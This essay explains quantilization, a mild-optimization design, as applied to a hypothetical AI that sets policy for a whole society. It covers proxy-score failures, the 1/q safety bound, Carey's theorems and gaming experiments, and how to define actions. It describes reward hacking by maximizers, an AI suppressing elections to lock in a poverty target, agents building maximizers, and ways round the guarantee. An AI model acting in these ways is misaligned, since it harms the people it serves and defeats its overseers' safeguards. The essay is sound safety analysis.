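# Choosing a base distribution for a mildly optimizing AI that sets policy for a whole society

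## Quantilization and its need for a trusted distribution of actions

A quantilizer is a proposed AI agent design that limits how hard the agent pursues its goal. An ordinary optimizing agent takes the highest-scoring action it can find. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, a trusted set of possible actions with a probability for each, ranks those actions by score, and picks at random from the best few percent. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, posted the idea in September 2015 and developed it in a workshop paper at the 2016 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. The design is a form of mild optimization, which means pursuing a goal well enough without searching for the most extreme way to achieve it. *Quantilization*, a reference page on LessWrong, the forum where much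 of the discussion took place, describes the design as more a theoretical tool than something one could build.

A superintelligent "governing AI" that sets policy for a whole society, from taxes and policing to energy and war, might have slightly wrong values despite its designers' efforts, without the designers knowing where the errors are. A quantilizer looks attractive in this case because it would keep the AI's choices near a trusted range of policies while still using its intelligence to sort better policies from worse ones. Someone has to supply that range, and the three obvious candidates are the record of what human institutions have done, a machine-learning model that imitates human governments, and the status quo, meaning a forecast of the policies the society would adopt if the AI did not intervene. Taylor and others discuss quantilizers for AI agents in general, so applying them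 to a whole society is an extrapolation.

### Why a nearly right score can select a terrible policy

An AI that chooses among policies needs a numerical estimate of how good each one is. This estimate, which may be wrong, is the proxy score, and any harm it leaves out is the hidden harm. A small mistake in the score usually leads to little harm if the policy is picked at random, but it can lead to great harm if the AI picks the policy with the highest score.

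Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that when a system optimizes a function of many variables but the objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be "highly undesirable". A maximizer will move an unscored variable a long way for even a tiny gain in score, because the objective doesn't penalize the move.

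A hypothetical score counts national income and life expectancy but omits privacy. Most policies that a ministry would ordinarily draft change privacy only slightly, so the omission hardly matters for them. But a few of the millions of possible policies add a month to life expectancy by monitoring what everybody eats, drinks and does all day. The score rises for the extra month and does not fall for the monitoring. A maximizer that searches widely enough will find those policies and rank them above everything a ministry would have drafted.

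*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of unsolved problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The survey distinguishes several ways this can happen. In a fairly mild one, a coach who drafts basketball players on height alone will find that the tallest picks play worse, on average, than he expected from their height, because height and ability correlate only loosely. A statistical correction can remove most of this error. In another, called extremal Goodhart, strong selection moves the choice into a region where the score no longer correlates with real value. Weak optimization may not reveal this, so the proxy can look fine at every level of capability anyone has tested and then fail at the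 next. Taylor and colleagues make a similar point about video games, where a learner that gets better at finding glitches can become less likely to win in the sense its programmers had in mind.

An AI could allow for its uncertainty about what people value by holding a probability distribution over the possibilities and maximizing the average. Demski and Garrabrant accept that this solves the problem in principle, if the distribution reflects the possible risks well enough. They doubt that anybody could count on that, because a powerful search would select proposals for looking good under that same distribution. Human judgment would be no more reliable under the same selection pressure.

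### Why aiming for "good enough" does not prevent it

The obvious remedy is to tell the system to stop at a satisfactory result, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that designers might build AI agents that satisfice expected reward, accepting any action whose expected score passes a threshold.

Taylor and colleagues show the flaw in satisficing with a paperclip factory. A clever system is told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips and may accept any strategy with at least a 99.9% chance of success. The first strategy it considers might be to make as many paperclips as is physically possible. That strategy may well meet the threshold, in which case the system accepts it. Bostrom acknowledges this problem. A threshold excludes actions that score badly, but the action a maximizer would choose scores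 very well. Satisficing works if the search happens to reach easy strategies before extreme ones, but nothing in the rule ensures that it will.

Capping the goal is no better. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system told to make only 1,000 paperclips, which then spends all its resources making sure that it made 1,000 and that its sensors did not miscount. A governing AI told to cut poverty below 5% could fail in the same way. Once poverty was below 5%, the AI could make success more certain only by removing whatever might push the rate up again, including elections that could bring in a different policy.

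Another problem with satisficing is that the agent might build a maximizer to do the job, since maximizing is a very effective way to clear a threshold. MIRI's *New paper*, which announces Taylor's work, gives this as an obvious objection. Taylor and colleagues note that many present-day systems optimize mildly only because they lack the resources to do otherwise. That protection weakens as the systems improve.

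### The quantilizer, step by step

Suppose a governing AI has to set a country's pension policy, and its designers already have a base distribution over pension policies that they trust. The AI then proceeds as follows.

1. It draws 1,000 candidate policies from the base distribution. Policies with a high probability turn up many times, and rare ones may not turn up at all.
2. It ranks the 1,000 by proxy score.
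3. It keeps the best 100 and discards the other 900.
4. It picks one of the 100 at random, each with an equal chance, and carries it out.

The fraction it keeps is q, here 100 out of 1,000, or 0.1. A smaller q means stronger optimization.

The exact definition dispenses with the sampling. Go down the ranking from the top, adding up the base probabilities, until the total reaches q. Every action in that stretch gets its base probability divided by q, which makes the new probabilities sum to one. Every action further down gets zero. (If the total would overshoot q partway through an action, that action gets only the share needed to reach it.)

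The AI ignores its ranking of the 100 finalists in the last step because nobody can rely on that ranking at the top end. If a policy comes first because the score overlooks something terrible, it is no more likely to be drawn than the policy in hundredth place. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely fine, even if nobody can vouch for any particular apple, whereas an optimizer might end up choosing only among bad ones.

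Everitt and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, developed a similar design for a learning agent that gets false reward readings in some states of its environment. In their simplest case, the agent can stay in any state. It explores until it has visited every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward reached a set level, goes there and stays. A maximizer would settle in the state with the highest reading, which could easily be corrupt. Everitt and colleagues prove that their agent's average shortfall against the best possible behaviour gets close to zero when corrupt states are a small enough fraction of all states. Their agent weights all states equally, which is harmless in a small artificial world. Weighting every possible law equally would not be, because most of those laws would be nonsense and many would be ruinous.

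At q = 1, the AI keeps all 1,000 candidates and picks one at random, which is the same as drawing a single policy from the base distribution. The proxy score has no effect, so the AI is a pure imitator. As q approaches 0, the AI keeps only the top of the ranking and becomes a maximizer, but it can still choose only actions in the base distribution's support, meaning those with a probability above zero. A policy outside the support is therefore ruled out at every q, however well it scores.

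### The guarantee

The attraction of the design is that one can prove something about it without knowing what the score has left out.

If a policy has probability p in a single draw from the base distribution, it appears 1,000p times on average in 1,000 draws. Each appearance has a 1 in 100 chance of being the final pick if it lands in the top 100, and no chance otherwise. So the chance that the AI carries out this policy is at most 1,000p × 1/100, or 10p. This bound holds however high the policy ranks, even if the score wrongly places it first.

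For general q the same reasoning gives

P(a) ≤ p(a) / q

where p(a) is the probability of action a under the base distribution and P(a) is its probability under the quantilizer. The quotient P(a)/p(a) is the probability ratio, and the quantilizer keeps it at or below 1/q for every action.

Now write c(a) for the hidden cost of action a and suppose that it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) keeps the inequality pointing the same way, and summing over all actions gives

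Σ P(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(a) c(a)

On the left is the expected hidden cost of using the quantilizer, and the sum on the right is the expected hidden cost of drawing straight from the base distribution. The first is therefore at most 1/q times the second. In the figures that MIRI gives, a 0.1-quantilizer costs at most 10 times as much in expectation as following the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. (The proof covers a single choice and leans on the assumption about negative values, so hidden effects of unlimited benefit as well as harm break it, and long runs of separate choices loosen it.)

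Demski and Garrabrant state the result in a form that a designer could use to choose f, the top fraction of actions that a quantilizer keeps. If the average error of the score over the trusted distribution is below c, the quantilizer overestimates the value of its choice by at most c/f in expectation. The worst case is that all the error falls in the top fraction. A designer who will accept an expected error of r would then set f to c/r. For example, if c is 0.2 points on some scale of welfare and r is 2 points, f is 0.1.

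Taylor proved that no rule can score higher than a quantilizer with the same guarantee, and Carey (2019), in *When to use quantilization*, explains why. If a rule makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does, the hidden cost might lie entirely on that action, and the guarantee fails. Any rule with the guarantee must therefore keep every action within that cap. The highest-scoring way to do this is to give the highest-ranked actions as much probability as the cap allows and the rest none, which is what a quantilizer does. Carey adds that some natural-looking compromises lack this guarantee. For example, an agent that maximizes score plus a bonus for actions common under the base distribution tends to settle on one fixed action, and its loss has no bound.

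The cap is also stricter than the penalty that developers commonly use when training chatbots. A commenter on *Explained simply*, an introductory post about quantilizers, points out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on human ratings, already includes a penalty for moving away from a base model. The penalty uses the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so a huge increase in the probability of one rare action can add very little to it. Raising an action's probability from one in a billion to one in a thousand, a millionfold increase, adds only about 0.013 to the divergence. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could raise the same action's probability to at most one in a hundred million.

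The cap also applies to delegation. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid the problem of satisficers building maximizers, provided that handing over the decision would be bizarre under the base distribution. Demski and Garrabrant are less comfortable because a quantilizing agent has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds new agents. The two views are compatible, since the protection comes entirely from the base distribution. This is a problem for government, because legislatures hand decisions to agencies, central banks and contractors all the time, and delegation would not be bizarre under a distribution that reflects ordinary government.

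### What the base distribution has to deliver

The proof limits the quantilizer's risk only relative to the risk of a random draw from the base distribution. If a random draw is dangerous, a quantilizer may be up to 1/q times as dangerous. The ceilings below assume, for illustration, that one policy in 10,000 in the base distribution is catastrophic in a way the score does not reflect.

| q | Policies kept out of 1,000 | Highest possible probability ratio | Highest possible chance of a catastrophic policy |
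|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 100 | 1% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 | 10% |

Staying near the top of the table is safer, but moving down it makes the AI more likely to pick something worth having. Taylor and colleagues say the main problem with quantilizers is that it is hard to define a distribution of actions where a random action from the top 1% will probably accomplish the task and a random action from the whole distribution is still safe.

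Suppose the base distribution consists of cautious, ordinary policies, of which one in 1,000 is good enough to justify having a governing AI and one in 10,000 is catastrophic. Then q must be about 0.001, and the ceiling on the probability of catastrophe is 10%. A bolder distribution in which one policy in ten is good enough would allow q = 0.1, but if one in 100 of its policies is catastrophic, the ceiling is still 10%. The ceiling is roughly the share of catastrophic policies divided by the share of good ones, so making the distribution more cautious or bolder helps only if it lowers that ratio. A base distribution is useful only if the ratio is very small.

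Carey reaches a related conclusion by asking when quantilization is useful. If no policy scores much better than any other, departing from the base distribution adds risk for little gain, and it is best to imitate. Quantilizing helps when some group of actions is both fairly common and much better than average. This may be true of ordinary tasks, but it is unclear whether it is true of governing a country, because many governments have already found any policy that meets both conditions.

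*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post on how one might build such a system, is more pessimistic. It says that nobody knows how to write down explicitly a distribution that one could sample many times without ever getting a bad output. The natural substitute is to train a generative model, a system that produces new examples resembling its training data, on the actions that people take. The post argues that quantilizing makes this model more dangerous to the extent that it makes it more powerful than a plain sample. The gain is also modest, since picking the best of 1,000 samples amounts to about ten bits of selection (ten successive halvings of the options), and every further bit doubles both the number of samples to generate and the ceiling on risk. A commenter objected that quantilizers are an alternative to systems that optimize from scratch, for cases where the training data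 is safe and the task needs little filtering, and are not meant to make generative models safer. The commenter also thought the trade-off between filtering and safety mattered less than the chance that the training distribution was unsafe from the start.

Carey offers an intuition for why a base distribution might be safe from the start. A teacher who writes a scoring rule may forget to penalize some kinds of failure, but he should not forget the mistakes he often makes, so the failures his rule misses should be rare in his own conduct. For this argument to apply to a society, its ordinary policies would have to be mostly free of grave harms that its scoring rule omits. That is a much stronger claim about a state than about a person demonstrating how to stack boxes, because a society can fail to score a harm that it has inflicted for so long that nobody notices it.

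Even with a base distribution in hand, someone would have to work out how to train a quantilizer, which a writer on risk-averse AI calls an open problem in a comment thread on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation. Demski and Garrabrant ask where "trusted" distributions come from, and how anyone would estimate the average error c or choose the acceptable risk r. They call quantilization risky because its operators can keep adjusting a parameter in a way that seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until a failure that may be sudden. The operators of a governing AI would be under constant pressure to lower q. A decade of decent results at q = 0.1 would look like a good argument for 0.05, but if one policy in 10,000 were catastrophic, those results would be little evidence that the base distribution was safe.

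## When the safety guarantee holds for a single decision

How low the operators could safely set q depends on how rare catastrophic policies are in the base distribution. No policy can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in that distribution, and the same limit applies to catastrophic policies as a group. If one base policy in 1,000 is catastrophic, the chance of catastrophe is at most 1% at q = 0.1 and at most 10% at q = 0.01. At q = 0.001 the limit is 100%, so there is no guarantee.

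| Share of base policies that are catastrophic | Ceiling at q = 0.1 | Ceiling at q = 0.01 | Ceiling at q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% |

A society that would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe from one decision would need, at q = 0.01, a base distribution in which at most one policy in a million is catastrophic. Checking this by observation would be very hard, because it would take three million draws without a catastrophe to establish, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about one in a million.

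### When the real risk reaches the ceiling

The ceiling is a worst case. If one policy in 1,000 in the base distribution is catastrophic, a million draws include about 1,000 catastrophic ones. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 keeps the 100,000 draws with the highest scores. If the score is unrelated to catastrophe, the quantilizer keeps about 100 of the catastrophic draws, and the risk stays at 0.1%, the same as for a random draw. If the score puts every catastrophic policy in the lower 90%, the risk is zero. The risk reaches 1% only if the quantilizer keeps all 1,000 catastrophic draws.

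The danger therefore depends on whether catastrophic policies tend to score well, as they would for some kinds of harm. For example, if the score counts cheap electricity but leaves out accident risk, energy policies that skimp on safety will rank near the top, because skimping helps make electricity cheap.

One reader of *Explained simply* suggested drawing from the 85th to the 95th percentile instead of the top tenth, since the highest scores may be the least trustworthy. Another commenter replied that the lower band would probably contain bad actions too. The change also doesn't improve the worst-case guarantee, because drawing from any tenth of the base distribution makes an action at most 10 times as likely as it was, and the lower band has a lower average score. The change would help only if the designers had reason to think that the harm is concentrated at the very top rather than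 just below it.

### Taylor's optimality theorem

Taylor's proof that no rule with the same guarantee can outscore a quantilizer depends on assumptions that Carey (2019) sets out in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* Under these assumptions, the true value of an action is its proxy score plus an effect that the designers do not know. The designers choose a rule for picking actions, and an imagined adversary then chooses the unknown effects to make that rule do as badly as possible.

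The adversary's only constraint is that the average hidden effect over the base distribution can be no worse than −k, where k is a number the designers trust. Without this constraint, the adversary could defeat any rule. Carey calls a base distribution that meets this condition k-adequate.

Suppose that hidden effects are never positive, so that they can only be costs. A quantilizer then has

guaranteed value = average score of the kept actions − k/q

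No other rule whose largest probability ratio is 1/q has a better guarantee, because the adversary can put the hidden costs on the action whose probability the rule has raised most. A rule that gives any probability to an action outside the base distribution's support has no guarantee, because the adversary can make that action as costly as it likes without changing the average cost under the base distribution. So for any rule there is a quantilizer with at least as good a guarantee, and the designers only have to choose q.

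That choice is sensitive to k. The figures below are for an illustrative case in which the scores of base policies follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and k is in the same units as the scores.

| q | Guaranteed value if k = 0.01 | If k = 0.1 | If k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure imitation) | −0.01 | −0.1 | −1 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.8 | −8.2 |
| 0.01 | 1.7 | −7.3 | −97 |
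| 0.001 | −6.6 | −97 | −997 |

With k = 0.1, the best q is about 0.18 and the guarantee is about 0.9. With k = 1, the best q is about 0.8 and the guarantee is −0.9, hardly better than imitation. The average score of the kept policies rises slowly as q falls, from 1.8 at q = 0.1 to 2.7 at q = 0.01, while the possible harm grows tenfold. A designer who underestimates k by a factor of ten can therefore pick a q that looks safe but is ruinous in the worst case.

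The theorem also assumes that designers know nothing about the hidden cost except its average over the base distribution. If they know more, they can do better than a plain quantilizer. For instance, if they are sure that all policies suspending elections are terrible, they can delete those policies before ranking the rest. A commenter on *Explained simply* argues that quantilization suits situations where a safe policy is easy to specify but the costs are hard to specify beyond being non-negative.

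### If hidden effects can also be good

Most policies have some good effects that nobody scored. Carey works out what happens to the theorem when the adversary can assign hidden benefits as well as hidden costs.

If hidden benefits are possible but never exceed some amount c, quantilizing still gives the best guarantee, but the guarantee gets worse by c × (1 − q)/q, which is nine times c at q = 0.1. This is because hidden benefits can offset hidden harms in the average. Suppose that the 90% of policies the quantilizer discards each carry a hidden benefit of c. The 10% it keeps can then each carry a hidden harm of 9c while the average over the whole base distribution is still zero, so someone who examined the distribution as a whole would find nothing wrong with it.

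The answer changes if hidden losses are bounded but hidden benefits are not. Let L be the worst possible hidden loss. A maximizer guarantees the highest available score minus L, and an imitator guarantees the average base score minus k. Carey proves that no rule can guarantee more than the better of these two. A quantilizer guarantees less than the maximizer, because the adversary can put a loss of L on everything it keeps and balance the average with large benefits on what it discards. The quantilizer then has the same loss as the maximizer but a lower score.

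If hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only imitation of the base distribution has a guarantee. Any other rule must take some action more often than the base distribution does and another less often. An adversary can then give the first a huge hidden harm and the second a huge hidden benefit, sized so that they cancel out over the base distribution. For example, if the base distribution contains two equally likely policies, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 always takes the higher-scoring one. If that policy has a hidden harm of 1,000 and the other has a hidden benefit of 1,000, imitation has an expected hidden effect of zero and the quantilizer has one of −1,000, a loss the adversary can make as large as it likes by increasing both effects.

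### Which assumption fits public policy

In his forum post, Carey called it unrealistic to assume that hidden effects are limited, because the actions of people or AI systems can bring astronomical benefits or harms. He thought a fully general, autonomous task was best modelled with effects that are unlimited in both directions, since even an action that a person has demonstrated can have complicated long-term consequences. Governing a whole society is about as general as a task can be. On that view, a governing AI would have a safety guarantee only if it imitated people, which could speed up government decisions without making them much wiser.

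A society can lose no more than everything it has, so its possible loss is finite. But if L is the loss of everything, the maximizer's guarantee is worthless, and imitation is better than a rule that permits total ruin. A limit on hidden benefits would be more useful, because it would restore the case where quantilization gives the best guarantee. That limit, c, would have to be small, though, since it worsens the guarantee by 9c at q = 0.1 and by 99c at q = 0.01.

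For ordinary public policy, c may not be small, because some dull policies with low scores may do a great deal of unnoticed good. A slow planning procedure may have prevented a disaster that nobody knows about, and a subsidy that looks wasteful may be preventing a regional collapse that would bring an extremist party to power. A governing AI that ranked policies by measured results would tend to discard both. This seems to be the weakest point in the case for using a quantilizer at this scale. Quantilization could lose these hidden benefits even if the base distribution contained no catastrophic policies.

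Carey listed conditions under which the assumption of purely harmful hidden effects would be reasonable for a given task:

- Doing better than a human by some modest factor is enough.
- People have put everything important either into the score or into their demonstrations.
- The AI does not make unseen, very large benefits rarer than they were.
- The score rises steeply enough among the better actions to make it worth departing from imitation.

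A decision about how fast state pensions should rise might meet all of these. Rewriting a constitution would probably fail the second and third. MIRI mentions a variant in Taylor's paper, targeted-impact quantilization, which requires the agent to have a low impact only within a specified domain. This could preserve more of the benefits of maximizing, but designers would have to say which domains matter, and problems in government often start in the neglected ones.

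According to MIRI, Taylor also found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions in the base distribution tend to have very high or very low expected value. A peacetime transport ministry would mostly avoid this problem, but a cabinet in a nuclear crisis would face it because almost everything it might ordinarily do has enormous stakes.

### Carey's experiments

Carey thought it an open question whether any important task meets these conditions, and he looked to experiments for an answer. He ran tests in three simulated environments where the AI's score differs from what the designer wants. The tests are seven years old and used small networks and simple games, so they are mainly of historical interest, but they are still a useful check on the theory.

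In Mountain Car, a car between two hills has to reach a finish line on the right-hand hill as quickly as possible. The proxy score was how far right the car was at each moment. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling, and the proxy score was its average forward lean at the ankle. In Video Pinball, the proxy score was the game's ordinary score, but the designer disapproved of trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table to keep it there indefinitely.

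Carey collected 901 human attempts at Mountain Car and 380 at Video Pinball. The experimenter played Mountain Car by hand, and the Video Pinball attempts came from a public dataset. The paper reports 3,835 attempts for Hopper, although its counts for the two players add up to 3,735. For each quantilizer, he ranked the attempts by proxy score and trained a neural network to copy only the top fraction q, with q set to 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 or 0.01. He compared these networks with one that copied all the attempts and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy score.

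The maximizers gamed the score in all three environments. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without crossing the line, the hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. In Mountain Car, the failure clearly came from the score, since Carey had chosen a learning method that could do well when given the true objective.

The quantilizers did better than the maximizers in Hopper, Mountain Car and Video Pinball. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation, while larger values of q made little difference. In the other two, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

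Quantilizing worked best in Hopper, where there was no guarantee, which is nearly the reverse of what the theory predicts. The guarantee applied only in Video Pinball, because the hidden effect there could only be a penalty. Quantilizing probably worked well in Hopper because human players who leaned further forward also tended to hop better, so copying the attempts with the most lean meant copying better players. This relation broke down only in postures that no human player had used, and the base distribution kept the quantilizer away from those. A guarantee bounds the harm when an adversary chooses the hidden effects, but it does not predict how well a quantilizer will do when no adversary chooses them.

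Carey also points out that his quantilizers were only approximations. They used samples from the base distribution rather than the distribution itself, and the networks copied the chosen attempts imperfectly. At q = 0.01, the networks had about 38 attempts to copy for Hopper, nine for Mountain Car and four for Video Pinball, which may explain some of the disappointing results. This shortage would be worse for national policy, where even a long record contains few independent cases of any one kind.

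### The argument that a quantilizer is a maximizer with a few bits

A 2021 post on LessWrong argued that quantilizers offer nothing that designers could not get from a maximizer with a very short output. A maximizer limited to n bits of output can choose among about 2ⁿ instructions, and the post claims that a quantilizer with q = 1/2ⁿ performs about as well on any goal, give or take a fixed number of bits. On this view, a quantilizer is a maximizer with log₂(1/q) bits of choice, which is about 3.3 bits at q = 0.1, 6.6 bits at q = 0.01 and 10 bits at q = 0.001.

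A quantilizer and a limited maximizer can each roughly match the other. Suppose the best instruction available to the limited maximizer is n bits long. About one in 2ⁿ randomly generated strategies will begin with that instruction, so if a quantilizer keeps the top 1/2ⁿ of strategies, everything it keeps must be at least as good. Conversely, suppose a quantilizer keeps the top 1/2ⁿ. In a numbered list of random strategies, one from that top fraction will almost certainly appear within the first few multiples of 2ⁿ entries. Its number takes only a little over n bits to write down, so the limited maximizer can choose it by giving the number.

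The post concludes that quantilizers were a failure, since MIRI's researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its input and output and were not satisfied.

Commenters replied that the argument assumes a base distribution of random strategies. For a coffee-making robot, almost all random motor commands produce twitching on the floor, so q would have to be extremely small before the robot did anything useful. But the base distribution could come from people who steer the robot with a joystick and succeed about half the time. The best quarter of their attempts will be better than the average attempt. One commenter described the result as a human imitator with a superintelligence attached that can contribute only two bits, used to pick one of the human attempts.

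The equivalence does not settle whether quantilizers are safe, though it may well be correct. Ten bits are enough to choose one of about 1,000 draft laws, and that choice is fairly safe if a competent civil service wrote the drafts. If the base distribution is random strategies instead, a short instruction such as "run this program" is comparatively common, and the program could do anything.

Bits are also a convenient measure of the protection a base distribution gives. A base probability of one in a billion is about 30 bits. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 can raise a policy's probability by a factor of at most 1,000, or about 10 bits. That leaves about 20 bits, so its chance of choosing the policy is at most one in a million. MIRI gives the example of an AI told to cure cancer that could reduce cancer rates by increasing the rate of some other terminal illness. If such a plan is improbable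 enough under the base distribution, a quantilizer is unlikely to adopt it, however well it scores.

A commenter on *Explained simply* worried that an AI could get around the safety guarantee by generating thousands of trivial variations on a dangerous plan. This would work if the AI drew up its own list of options and gave each an equal weight. It fails against a fixed base distribution, because dividing a plan with a probability of one in a million into 1,000 versions leaves their total probability at one in a million.

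### Capping the ratio or penalizing the average

A quantilizer limits rare actions more strictly than the KL penalty that developers use when training language models. It gets the highest score possible for a given worst-case expected harm, while a system that perfectly maximizes score minus a KL penalty gets the highest score possible for a given average departure from the base distribution.

The optimal solution under a KL penalty multiplies the base probability of each action by e^(s/β), where s is the action's score and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) describes training on human feedback as this kind of exponential tilting and argues that it can amplify errors when the learned score does not match true quality.

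If scores can only range from −1 to 1, the tilting caps the ratio at e^(2/β). At β = 0.5 the cap is about 55, comparable to that of a quantilizer with q = 0.02. At β = 0.1 it is about 485 million. Dividing β, the penalty's weight, by five has in effect removed the cap, whereas dividing q by five makes a quantilizer's cap only five times as high. If scores have no upper limit, the penalty implies no cap.

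For a society, the main concern is how much harm the AI's constraint allows. A policy with a base probability of one in a billion and a hidden cost of a billion units contributes one unit to the expected cost of a random draw from the base distribution. An agent under a KL penalty could raise the policy's probability to one in 1,000 with almost no penalty, which would raise that contribution to a million units. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can raise it to at most ten units.

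The KL penalty does give a guarantee for milder kinds of harm. For any positive number λ, a standard inequality gives

expected hidden cost ≤ (1/λ) × (KL divergence + ln E[e^(λc)])

where c is the hidden cost and E is the average over the base distribution. If no policy can do more than a moderate amount of harm, the term on the right is small and the bound is useful. If harms are heavy-tailed, so that enormous ones are rare but not rare enough to ignore, the average of e^(λc) is infinite and the inequality is empty. Historical losses from government may well be of this kind. The quantilizer's bound needs only the ordinary average of the hidden cost to be finite.

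Developers can't check the cap while training a model in the usual way, because the largest ratio may belong to an action so rare that it never appears in any sample. They can avoid the problem by choosing among samples instead of training. Another commenter on *Explained simply* calls drawing N actions and taking the best of them almost as good as quantilizing, and simpler. An action can win only if it is among the N draws, so its probability is at most N times its base probability. The best of 1,000 draws therefore obeys the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 0.001. It scores slightly lower, since the winner is on average about 0.1% from the top of the base distribution, compared with 0.05% for the quantilizer.

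Research on how training behaves in practice is more reassuring about rare actions than the KL example. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning from a starting policy, which plays the part of the base distribution. They proved that if the proxy score is wrong only about outputs that the starting policy produces rarely enough, the errors have a negligible effect, because each output influences training in proportion to its probability. An AI may in principle gain a great deal by making a one-in-a-billion action common, but gradual training hardly pushes it in that direction.

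The proof covers a simplified model with a single input and exact calculations. It limits how probable the misjudged outputs can be before training, and this limit shrinks exponentially with the length of training. Suppose features have length one and scores are as wrong as they can be. The proof then guarantees that the trained policy stays within one percentage point of a policy trained on the true score only if the initial probability is below about one in 2 million for one unit of training time, or about one in 50 billion for two. These are sufficient conditions, and real training may be more forgiving. By contrast, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 keeps the chance of a group of actions below 1% if their base probability is below one in 10,000, regardless of how the quantilizer was trained.

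Shang and colleagues also found that training can stall for an arbitrarily long time around mediocre outputs that the starting policy produces often, even when better ones exist. They conclude that overall accuracy isn't enough to judge a proxy score, because the score's effect also depends on the starting policy and the learning method. Likewise, a score for public policy could be accurate for 99% of ordinary policies, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could still choose entirely from the remaining 1%. Designers would learn more from studying the few ordinary policies that the score ranks highest than from measuring the score's average error.

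## What counts as one action when the decision is a society's policy

The theory of quantilizers gives each action a probability. An action is obvious for a robot (a command to a motor) or a video game (a button press), but not for a government. There, one action could be a single rule (such as a speed limit), a legislative package, a constitution, or everything the state does over several decades. The designers can choose any of these units and the safety guarantee will hold, but only for the unit they chose. Their choice also changes the base distribution and the meaning of q.

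### From a single rule to a whole constitution

Suppose a budget has 20 provisions whose scores are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A governing AI with q = 0.1 could treat each provision as an action and draw each one from the top tenth of its options. Each provision would then score about 1.75 on average, and the whole budget about 35. Or it could treat the whole budget as one action and draw from the top tenth of complete budgets. Those budgets would score only about 7.8 on average, because nearly all of them mix good provisions with bad ones.

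The same q therefore gives more than four times as much improvement with the smaller unit, but much less protection. If the AI draws complete budgets, no budget can become more than 10 times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If it draws the provisions one at a time, a particular budget can become 10²⁰ times as likely.

Small units also lose information about which rules go together. Suppose that 10% of countries require a digital identity card for banking and travel, and 10% let the police suspend identity documents without a court order. Either rule may be tolerable alone, and only one country in 1,000 has both. An AI that draws whole packages at q = 0.1 has at most a 1% chance of adopting both. If it draws each rule from a separate list, it could adopt each with certainty if that rule scores well, so the chance of having both can rise from 0.1% to 100%. Drawing the second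 rule only from countries that have the first would lower that maximum to 10%, because just 1% of those countries allow suspension without a court order.

Large units keep these links, but designers can learn much less about such units. Millions of trouble-free draws might be available for parking regulations, but countries have adopted far too few constitutions to provide a sample that large.

### Counting the options

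Designers also have to decide when two proposals are the same. Suppose a ministry lists five ways to pay for hospitals and gives each a 20% chance of being chosen. A clerk then replaces one of them, a payroll tax, with ten versions that differ only in wording, so the list has 14 entries. If each entry gets an equal chance, the payroll tax now has 10 chances in 14, or 71%, although the ministry's real choices haven't changed.

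Ranking the entries does not remove the distortion. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) applies quantilization to a list of equally weighted outcomes, with those tied at the cutoff score sharing the remaining probability. If the payroll tax scores lowest of the five options and q = 0.5, a quantilizer choosing from five entries keeps the best two and half of the third, so it never picks the payroll tax. If the payroll tax instead takes up ten of 14 entries, the quantilizer keeps seven entries' worth, made up of the four other options and three entries' worth of payroll tax. It then picks the payroll tax, still the worst option, with a probability of 3/7, or about 43%.

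Splitting an action into versions is harmless under a fixed base distribution, because the versions share the probability the action already had. But a distribution built by counting texts favours whatever people wrote out many times. If 30 American states pass copies of the same bill, a count of statutes includes it 30 times but includes a French national statute only once. A lobby that understood the method could make its preferred measure more probable by getting friendly legislators to file it repeatedly.

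Counting actions can also mislead when many of them lead to the same place. Everitt and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, describe an agent that can go to either of two places. One has a true reward just below 1, and the other has a reward reading of 1 but a true reward of 0. One action leads to the good place, and all the others lead to the corrupt one. If there are 100 actions, for example, learning methods that sometimes try an arbitrary action will spend nearly all their time in the corrupt place. A quantilizer that chooses between the two places, with equal weight on each, goes to the good one half the time.

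Merging proposals with the same effect would solve the payroll tax problem, but designers would need a rule for what counts as the same effect. A tax on petrol and a tax on diesel could be one option or two. Philosophers know the same problem from the principle of indifference, which gives options equal probability when there is no reason to think one more likely than another. The probabilities depend on how one divides up the options, and no division is neutral.

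### The same law under a governing AI

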